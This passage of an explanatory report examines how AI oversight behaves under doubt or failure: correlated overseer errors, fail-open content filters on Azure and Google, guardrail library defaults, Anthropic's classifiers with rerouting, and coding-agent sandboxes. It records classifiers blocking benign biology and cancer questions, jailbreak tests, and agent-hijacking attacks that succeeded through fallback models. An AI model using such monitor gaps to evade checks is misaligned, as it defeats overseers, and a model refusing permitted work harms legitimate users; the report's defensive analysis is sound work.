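"Any of two" misses a harmful action only when both overseers miss it, which happens 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent). "Two of three" misses one when at least two overseers do, which happens 2.8 percent of the time (2.7 percent for exactly two and 0.1 percent for all three). The best rule, like the best default, depends on q. "Any of two" costs least when 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and "two of three" costs least when 1 in 100,000 is. The two rules cost the same at about 1 in 23,000.

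Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) shows the same pattern for industrial sensors. In its example, a single device has a 3.3 percent chance of failing when needed. One-out-of-two voting reduces this to 0.14 percent but doubles the rate of spurious trips. Two-out-of-three voting reduces it to 0.43 percent and cuts spurious trips to about one five-hundredth of the single device's rate. Kenexis calls two-out-of-three voting the most costly and complex arrangement, and recommends a single device wherever one can meet the targets for both failures and spurious trips.

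Engineers have tended to pay more attention to missed trips than to spurious ones (unnecessary shutdowns). IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function, but Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, reports that engineers often ignore this requirement. Ye gives reasons to follow it: spurious trips interrupt production and can also make a plant less safe. Operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it, and people can make mistakes during the restart after each shutdown.

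A voting rule also needs a default for an overseer that does not vote, even when the others can still reach a verdict. Suppose one of three overseers is down and two votes are needed to block an action. If the missing vote counts as a block (failing closed), either remaining overseer can stop the action, and the group misses 1 percent of harmful actions and blocks 2 percent of harmless ones. If it counts as an allow (failing open), both must vote to block, and the group misses 19 percent of harmful actions.

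### Why overseers fail together

The figures for voting assume that the overseers' errors are independent. Two overseers miss only 1 percent of harmful actions if the second catches 90 percent of those the first missed. If both are copies of the same model and read the same text, the second may catch none of the actions the first missed.

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a device's failures that also affect the other devices in its group. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, works through a shutdown system with three sensors, one controller and two valves. If failures are independent, the system's chance of failing when needed is about 0.00075. If 5 percent of the sensor failures and 10 percent of the valve failures have a shared cause, the chance is about 0.0022, about three times as high. Most of the increase comes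 from the valves, either of which could stop the flow on its own.

Real beta factors may be higher than engineers assume. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 percent for the main kinds of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an industry handbook. The number of shared failures varied widely between installations, so the new averages may not fit a particular plant.

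AI models make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated the equivalent number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

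Other studies of AI judges give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families did not reliably help, because judges from the same family shared more errors on one dataset but not on another. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

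These studies tested models on language tasks and comparisons of answers, so their correlations may not hold for harmful actions by agents. But they suggest how far off the invented figures could be. If two overseers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, "any of two" would miss about 4.5 percent of harmful actions instead of 1 percent, and "both must block" would stop about 0.4 percent of harmless actions instead of 0.01 percent.

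Giving overseers different evidence may help more than adding models that read the same material. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested rules for approving payments. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two separate sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, but it blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments instead of 7.4 percent.

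## What do content filters do when they fail?

The content filters that Microsoft and Google run for their cloud customers fail open during an outage. The model still answers, and the unscreened answer reaches the customer's application. Both companies give customers some way to detect this, but a customer who wants the application to fail closed has to write that code.

A hosted filter runs on the model provider's servers. An application sends the user's prompt to the provider, whose classifiers score it before the model receives it. They also score the model's reply before the provider returns it to the application. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. They cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Optional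 classifiers check for other problems, such as attempts to make the model break its rules. Microsoft can also screen each tool call an agent makes and its result, but both features are still in preview.

Text can get past a working filter if the filter isn't set up to check it. Microsoft's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, and Google's does not screen uploaded PDFs when it runs as part of the model service. Kong sells a gateway that companies put between their applications and AI models. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the gateway's connection to Amazon's filter checks only the input by default, so the model's replies go through unchecked unless an administrator changes a setting.

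### Azure's error object

When Azure's filter blocks a prompt, the application receives an error with status code 400. When the filter blocks a reply, the application receives status code 200, which ordinarily means success, but the field that gives the reason the reply ended contains "content_filter".

If the filter is down or does not finish in time, Azure returns the reply unfiltered, also with the code 200. In Microsoft's example, the reply's listed reason for ending is "length", one of the two ordinary values for a reply that passed the filter. The only sign that filtering failed is an error object, a small block of data attached to the reply, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

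This rule has lasted through several changes to the product's name. It was in Microsoft's 2024 guide, *Content filtering*, and was still there in November 2025 and in the April 2026 version, by which time the service was part of a platform called Foundry. The older guides place the error object in a field called content_filter_result, but the newest calls the field content_filter_results, so a program that looks only for the older name could miss every failure. The singular may simply have been a mistake, since the 2024 guide already used the plural for ordinary results.

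### Model Armor skips the check

Model Armor is Google's filter for prompts and replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or replies.

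Some configuration faults are treated differently. When Model Armor is set to block violations, it still reports problems with permissions or quotas. A customer can attach a template, which is a saved set of filter settings, to a request. If the platform sends the request to a region where that template does not exist, the request fails.

It makes sense to permit requests during an outage and deny them after a configuration fault, because an outage usually ends without any action by the customer, while a misspelled template name remains until someone corrects it. Ignoring the misspelled name could leave every request unscreened for months, whereas refusing the request exposes the error the first time a developer tests the application. Azure likewise returns an error when a request names a filter configuration that does not exist. Google's handling of regions does not fit this reasoning, because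 the platform skips the check in regions without Model Armor, even though they may lack it for a long time.

A company can also run Model Armor without blocking anything. Floor settings are the minimum protection for all of a project's requests to Gemini models, but the command that turns them on for the platform starts them in inspect-only mode, which detects violations and lets them through. This mode is useful for counting false positives before turning on blocking, but the company can't view the results unless it also enables Google's logging service.

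The platform also ignores its own built-in safety filters for any request that uses a template. Google Cloud does not describe any return to those filters if Model Armor fails, so the model's own training may be the only protection left. With floor settings, a customer can run Model Armor and the built-in filters together, and the stricter result applies, so the customer is less exposed to a Model Armor outage.

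### Making the filter fail closed

An application that uses Azure can fail closed by holding each reply until it has evidence that the filter ran:

1. Use a version of Azure's interface that returns annotations, which are the filter's ratings for each category. The general release of February 2024 does.
2. Hold the whole reply, including any tool calls in it. Do not show or run anything yet.
3. If the status code is not 200, treat the request as refused.
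4. If the reason for ending is "content_filter", treat the reply as blocked, even if some text has arrived.
5. Look for the error object under both field names. If it is there, withhold the reply and send the request again, up to a small fixed number of times.
6. Require a rating for all four categories, and a result from every optional classifier that the application relies on. Check the results for the prompt as well as the reply. If the application asked for several replies, check each one. Treat anything missing as a failed check.
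7. Test the code with two made-up responses, one that contains the error object and one that contains no filter results. The application should refuse both.

Microsoft recommends checking for the error object, but that check alone works like a denylist because it rejects only replies with a known sign of failure. Requiring a rating for every category works like an allowlist, so it also catches failures that nobody anticipated, such as a renamed field.

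The extra requirement matters because a reply that passed the filter can look exactly like one whose error object was lost in transit. Microsoft's example of a reply that passed contains no moderation details. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, filter results can also be empty because annotations are switched off or the application uses an old version of the interface.

Software between the provider and the application can hide the filter's signals too. By default, Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, raises an error for a filtered reply only if the reply is empty. If the provider returns partial text along with the "content_filter" mark, the framework passes that text on as ordinary output. Developers who use a framework should therefore run the made-up responses through it as well as their own code.

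Failing closed is harder with Model Armor. When it blocks a prompt, the response gives Model Armor as the reason, but Google Cloud describes no field that marks a skipped check, so a response without a block could have passed the filter or bypassed it. An application could check the logs for each request's screening result before releasing the reply, if the entries arrive quickly enough. A more direct method is to call Model Armor's own interface, as Google Cloud advises for documents. The application would send the prompt to Model Armor, wait for a readable result showing that it passed, send the prompt to the model, and then screen the reply in the same way. This adds two network calls to every exchange but lets the application detect every screening failure.

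### Filtering text after the user has it

Chatbots usually stream their replies so users can start reading before the model has finished writing. Streaming complicates inline filtering because a classifier needs a stretch of text to judge. In Azure's default mode, the service collects a chunk of the reply, screens it and releases it if it passes, so users see the text arrive in bursts. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default for Amazon's service, with some delay while the scan finishes.

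Azure also offers an asynchronous filter, which sends each piece of text to the application immediately and screens it afterwards. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees that the stop signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 words of English, enough for a customer's address and card number or a short set of dangerous instructions.

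Like any asynchronous check, this amounts to default-permit even when everything works, and a later block can only cut off the rest of the reply. Microsoft advises applications to remove the offending text from the screen when the signal comes. That may help if a person has had only half a second to read the text, but not if a program has already run it as a command.

In Microsoft's sample data, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the application receives the opening words one at a time before a message blocks the reply. That message covers characters 65 to 1,056. In another sample, where the reply is harmless, the "stop" mark arrives before the last filter result. An application that treated "stop" as clearance would act on the end of the reply before receiving its filter result.

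The filter's messages include check_offset, the position up to which it has finished screening. An application could show only the text before that position, but this would bring back the wait for the filter that the asynchronous mode removes.

Microsoft announced the mode in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, November 2023). In 2024 it was a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters, but it is now available to all customers. Microsoft recommends it for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Customers who choose it may give up some legal protection, since Microsoft's copyright commitment may not cover protected material that the filter flags late.

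Some developers choose the asynchronous filter for speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, addresses the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. One fix that users have reported is switching the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". A developer who does this to fix a display problem also changes the application's default from deny to permit.

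### Libraries that make the default a setting

Companies can also add their own checks with a guardrail library, which is code that runs inside the application, or with a gateway that the application's traffic passes through. Many of these products let the operator choose what happens when a check fails, so the default matters mainly for operators who never look at the setting.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes Guardrails, a library that wraps the code an application uses to call a model. The security company Mend describes its own similar library in *Error handling*. Cisco's *Fail modes* covers DefenseClaw, which checks the prompts and tool calls of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. MuleSoft makes a gateway that can send traffic to Amazon's filter.

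| Product | Default when a check fails | What the application or operator sees | How to reverse the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails | The request continues | "Not triggered", the same value as for a clean pass | Turn on a strict mode that raises an error |
| Mend's library | The request continues | A mark that the check failed to run | Turn on a strict mode that raises an error |
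| Cisco's DefenseClaw | The prompt or tool call goes ahead | A warning on the error output | Change two settings, one for an unreachable checker and one for an unreadable reply |
| MuleSoft's gateway | The gateway rejects the request | Status code 503 ("service unavailable") | Turn on "Fail Open" |

OpenAI and Mend both call their permissive mode "fail-safe" and their strict mode "fail-secure". A developer who knows "fail-safe" in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense would expect it to mean the strict mode.

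OpenAI's example of a failed check is an invalid model name, which is the kind of configuration fault for which Microsoft and Google return an error. Under OpenAI's default, if a developer misspells the name of the checking model, the application appears to work but never runs that check. In strict mode, the first test would raise an error.

The two libraries also differ in what they do when a working check finds a violation. OpenAI's library blocks the request by default, according to OpenAI's *Tripwires*. Mend's library returns the result and leaves the application to act on it, as Mend's *Enforcement* explains. An operator who turns on only Mend's strict mode could therefore have an application that stops when a check breaks but continues when a check works and finds something harmful.

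Hooks in Cisco's DefenseClaw send each prompt or tool call to a gateway program for a verdict, which can fail in two ways. If the gateway is unreachable, Cisco considers a short gap in monitoring better than disabling the developer's tool while the gateway restarts. If the gateway returns an unreadable answer, Cisco considers a misconfiguration likely and notes that blocking would make it impossible to ignore. Despite this reason to block, Cisco recommends letting the prompt or tool call through after an unreadable answer on developers' laptops, build machines and ordinary production systems. It recommends blocking on unreadable answers for stricter production systems, and blocking on both kinds of failure only for regulated services that several customers share. Anyone who blocks on both should have an alarm that calls a person as soon as the gateway goes down, because the agents stop with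 it.

DefenseClaw's configuration also contains an older setting called fail_mode, which defaults to "closed", but the hooks ignore it. An administrator who sees this setting could reasonably conclude that the product fails closed, when it fails open.

MuleSoft's gateway waits five seconds for Amazon's filter before it rejects a request, unless an administrator sets a different limit, from one second to 30. When a check fails closed, this limit matters almost as much as the choice between default-permit and default-deny, because a short limit causes requests to be rejected whenever the filter is slow and a long one keeps users waiting during an outage.

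### The providers' case for availability

Failing open is easier to defend for a chatbot's filter than for most other overseers. The model behind the filter has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, so some protection remains when replies go unscreened. Most of its replies are also harmless. Many customers share one filter, so failing closed would block replies even in applications where a bad one would do little harm. Microsoft also monitors Azure for misuse separately from the filter, so it may still catch a customer who abuses the service during an outage.

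Another advantage of Azure's design is that it lets the customer decide whether to use an unscreened reply. An application that receives a reply and an error object can show the reply or discard it. If Azure withheld the reply, a customer willing to accept it unscreened could not get it back. A tutoring service for children and a tool that summarizes a company's own meeting notes can therefore use the same filter with different defaults. However, only developers who know about the error object have this choice, and Microsoft's default applies to the rest.

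Some other vendors reject the case for availability. Akka, which sells a platform for running agents, makes its required checks fail closed on an error or a timeout. Its *Streaming and flow control* argues that a check that failed open would stop working under heavy load, which is when it matters most. This is persuasive if an attacker is causing the load, but when ordinary traffic is causing it, the unscreened requests are about as harmless as usual, and failing closed would turn away customers at the busiest time.

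Two posts on Microsoft's help forum show how customers experience a filter failure under each default. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) asked in April what had changed after Azure began refusing requests because of an invalid filter policy. Other users apparently had the same problem, and a Microsoft moderator suggested creating new filters as a workaround to reduce their downtime. Klymok (2025) set up a custom filter for an agent and tried to trigger every category in it, but the filter never triggered and the agent kept answering normally. The first customer lost working time, but the refused requests made the fault obvious. Klymok found the fault only by testing for it, much as Saltzer would have predicted.

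The choice of default matters more if filters fail often, but neither Microsoft's guide nor Google Cloud's gives a failure rate. If failures are brief and scattered, the choice makes little difference on Azure, because an application that fails closed can resend the request and will usually get a screened reply. In an outage of several hours, retrying does not help, and the application has to either stop replying or send unscreened replies. Azure customers can measure the failure rate by counting the error objects in their own traffic.

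## How do constitutional classifiers handle doubtful cases?

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers score how likely each request and reply is to be harmful, and intervene when the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines whether they block most doubtful cases or let most of them through, with a lower threshold blocking more. Anthropic has set it low for cybersecurity and biology on Claude Fable, its strongest public model, but usually sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

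### From a written list to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The developers start with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. In the paper's chemistry example, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while forbidden content includes help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

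A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for the categories on both sides. The developers vary these examples by translating and rewording them, add simulated attacks and ordinary harmless conversations, and train the classifiers on the result. To change the policy, they edit the constitution and generate new examples. The trained classifier scores even requests that the constitution never mentions, so an unlisted case becomes either a clear case or a doubtful one.

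The first version used two classifiers, one that read the user's request and one that read only the reply. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. The user kept any text that had already arrived, and the system could not resume the reply even if the rest would have been harmless.

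Either classifier can block an exchange on its own. Sharma and colleagues tested the system on a sample of requests from people they had paid to attack it. With safety training alone, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14 percent of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

### The threshold sets the default

The prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too high a rate for a commercial chatbot. The developers had put robustness first when they chose its thresholds. In testing, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. None got detailed answers to all ten test questions.

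An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74 percent. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95 percent of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14 percent without them.

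Only part of this improvement came from moving the threshold. The developers also expanded the list of allowed content and used more varied training data, which helped the classifiers tell harmful and harmless requests apart. On a sample of the earlier attacks, the improved version let fewer through than the prototype, even though it refused far fewer requests overall. The comparison somewhat favors the improved version, because the attackers had designed those attacks to beat the prototype.

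Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the chemical weapons version by trying many combinations for the two classifiers. Among those that stayed within fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection, they chose the combination that caught the most attacks.

With this method, developers don't have to estimate the harm from a chemical weapon, but that harm also has no direct effect on the threshold. They decide how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse and accept whatever false negatives remain. If a new model could give much more dangerous help, the classifier would be no more cautious unless somebody changed the limits.

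A limit on average refusals can also hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would see refusals rise by more than the 0.38-point average.

### A first stage that can afford false alarms

Some replies look harmless unless the reader also knows the request. To address this weakness in the first design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads the two together. It was more robust than the original pair of classifiers but took 50 percent more compute to run, so they looked for a way to use it less often.

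Their answer was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first stage never refuses anything by itself, so its false alarms cost computing time but do not annoy users. The developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. In effect, its verdict in a doubtful case is "ask", with a second model answering in place of a person. (Claude Code's automatic approver also has two stages.)

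In the first cascade, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage. The first-stage model was about a third of the size of the second, so it accounted for roughly 77 percent of the compute (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10). The production version replaced the first-stage model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds almost no compute because it uses the internal calculations the guarded model already makes while writing its reply.

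The table gives results for the four systems Cunningham and colleagues compared. A "high-risk attack" is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
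| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues tested the production version on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. If every escalated exchange had been refused, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high.

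The saving in computation is clear, but the other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. But in their own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073 percent, and the production version refused slightly more than the plain cascade. There were also so few successful attacks that chance could explain some of the differences. No attack on the plain cascade from the paid program answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

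A cascade still applies default-permit to whatever its first stage lets through, because the second stage never checks it. In the production version, the first stage is a probe that also influences the final decision. Its score counts for 55 percent of the total and the second classifier's for 45 percent, so the second classifier cannot simply overrule the probe. Combining them works well partly because the probe uses the model's internal state instead of the text, so their scores are less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

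OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for a dangerous subject, such as biology, instead of an attempted attack.

### Fable 5's safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic had tuned them to be cautious and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. On average, they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one session can contain many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover many more subjects.

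Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block that too. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding weaknesses that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and reading security logs.

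The classifiers are meant to allow benign requests and much of the low-risk category, but they also have what Anthropic calls a safety margin. They allow a request only if it looks very clearly safe, so they block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. This makes them default-deny in doubtful cases. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company admits it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but argues that building a precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a good argument for releasing early to programmers, since the biology filter rarely affects them, but biologists got little from the early release except the weaker model,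 which was already available.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and had retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research but does not give a false-negative rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive threshold.

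Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now allows it to look for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction comes from permitting requests that the old rules forbade, rather than from greater accuracy.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, another Claude model usually answers it, and the user receives a notice. At launch, the substitute model was always Claude Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.1, flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Users can choose to have Fable refuse instead, according to the news story *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

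Rerouting makes a false positive cheaper, which justifies flagging more requests. Suppose that a harmful answer costs $1,000 from the strong model and $100 from the weak one. A harmless user loses $10 from a refusal but only $1 from getting a weaker answer. If the only choices are allowing and refusing, refusal has the lower expected cost when the chance of harm is above about 1 percent. With rerouting as a third choice, the cheapest response depends on the chance of harm as follows:

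| Chance that the request is harmful | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1% | The strong model answers |
| Between about 0.1% and 8% | The weak model answers |
| Above about 8% | Refuse |

In this invented example, rerouting sends the weak model many requests that would otherwise have gone to the strong model, and some that the system would have refused. Rerouting only makes sense if the weak model's answers do less harm.

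That condition can fail, because a stronger model may also be better at refusing. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5.1, which found that Fable with its fallback models was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

The report also covers tests in which attackers tried to take control of the model while it worked as an agent. In one, 64 percent of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came through a fallback's response, with none through Fable 5.1's 2,826 direct responses. In a test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product. The tests show that rerouting can expose an agent to attacks that a refusal would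 have stopped. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, though, because the classifiers had sent the fallbacks the requests that looked most dangerous.

Rerouting also lowers the quality of harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. According to paddo, the tasks were in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, and none was about cybersecurity.

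Users objected to the false positives soon after Fable 5's launch. The same news story reported that basic questions about cancer went to the weaker model. After Anthropic withdrew the model in June and brought it back in July, some users thought it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the July version's new classifier blocked a recently reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases.

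The sharpest complaints concerned a safeguard that users could not see, which applied to the development of advanced language models. Open-source researchers and AI safety experts criticised it (Fortune, 2026). In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to learn how to avoid it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible and warned that false positives might increase.

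Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but hiding a safeguard removes the main advantage Saltzer saw in default-deny. People who do not know the system has restricted them cannot complain, so the developer does not learn about mistaken restrictions.

Developers who build on Claude have to configure rerouting themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its software for testing models, says that automatic fallback works only through Anthropic's own interface. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, the software ignores the setting and gives a warning, so a flagged request ends in a refusal. The practice now extends beyond Fable, as Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists permitted fallback models for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

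### Exemptions for vetted users

No threshold can separate a penetration tester from a criminal if both send the same request. Anthropic makes this point about high-risk dual-use work, where the difference is who is doing it and with whose permission. It planned to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it had a better way to limit access to people it could trust.

By then, a small group of trusted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers already had a version without those blocks, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched alongside Fable 5 in June. Anthropic has since widened access to the Mythos models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for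 Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that Mythos's more permissive safeguards are the only difference. This arrangement adds an allowlist of people to a content classifier, and doubtful requests from unvetted users are still treated as dangerous.

The exemptions are partial. A life scientist who joins the biology program for Mythos 5.1 gets safeguards designed for professional research, but all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic has also built Mythos 5.1 into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Customers can benefit from the model's ability to find weaknesses but cannot give it their own instructions.

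Vetting takes time and excludes many legitimate users. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, although it planned to include foreign partners. Joining a vetted program does not guarantee a useful exemption. paddo cites a commenter who claimed to be in the cybersecurity program and still found Fable unusable for building systems that detect attacks, though this is a single anecdote from before the program included Mythos. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* was inviting security teams to apply for access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

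### When the classifier itself fails

If a constitutional classifier crashes or times out, it could fail open and let the request through, as Microsoft's and Google's filters do, or fail closed and block it. The main text of the two papers on these classifiers does not specify which happens, and neither do Anthropic's launch announcements for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The nearest published case comes from the 2025 tests, when one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error in the surrounding software. The output classifier had flagged the reply correctly, but participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after a flag.

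Rerouting can fail if the fallback model is unavailable, for example because it has reached its usage limit. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the developer then receives a refusal that may name another model to try. The request does not go back to Fable, so rerouting fails closed.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June because of US export controls, not a classifier outage. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore applied default-deny, suspending access for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not affect, for more than two weeks.

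Failing closed would block far fewer exchanges in a cascade than with a single classifier. If the second stage of the production version went down, Anthropic could refuse only the 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe escalates and let the rest continue. Alternatively, it could let the probe decide alone. In a test on about 7,000 stored attack attempts, a probe alone performed nearly as well as the small external classifier when both had the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

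## What may an agent do when no rule applies or a check crashes?

Coding agents that run in a sandbox usually refuse or ask when a command tries to reach a website that no rule mentions. When a check crashes, many agent programs let the action go ahead.

### How a sandbox treats unlisted files and websites

A coding agent can run almost any command its user could type, and nobody can list them all in advance. A sandbox instead lists the folders that commands may write to and the websites they may connect to. These limits also apply to every program a command starts, so an unfamiliar script can run, but only within them.

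OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace (the current project folder and some temporary folders). Codex must ask before it edits a file elsewhere or uses the network. A few folders in the workspace stay read-only, including those holding the project's version history and Codex's own settings. Claude Code protects similar files, and Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions. For projects without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

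In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts have full internet access so they can install what the project needs, but the agent then starts with the internet off. Before the agent starts, Codex also removes any passwords and other secrets the user supplied for setup. For users who turn the internet on, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises allowing only the necessary domains and request methods.

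In the local version of Codex, turning on the network gives commands default-permit access to the whole internet unless the user also turns on a separate filter. The filter applies default-deny to both unlisted sites and failed checks. Its list of permitted sites starts empty, and Codex looks up each site's address before allowing a connection, blocking the connection if the lookup fails or times out.

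*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the network policy that applies when OpenAI's own staff use Codex. Codex can connect to expected destinations, such as Microsoft's login site and OpenAI's own domains, but not to unwanted ones, such as pastebin.com, a text-sharing site. Any unfamiliar domain needs approval, which may come from a second model instead of a person. In the earlier example, the agent's upload of a report to a file-sharing site would wait for approval unless the policy already allowed or blocked that site. The company's settings prevent staff from avoiding the policy by running Codex without a sandbox.

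Claude Code's sandbox, which is off until the user turns it on, applies default-deny to writing and default-permit to reading. Commands in it can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But they can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user protects those files. Reading a password does little harm while commands have nowhere to send it, but once the user approves a website, they can send that site anything they can read. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the guide, warns that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could leak keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

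Commands in this sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and that checks each site's name against the user's lists. A program that does not use the proxy cannot connect, even to a permitted site. The check should also fail closed, because a command would lose its only connection if the proxy crashed.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

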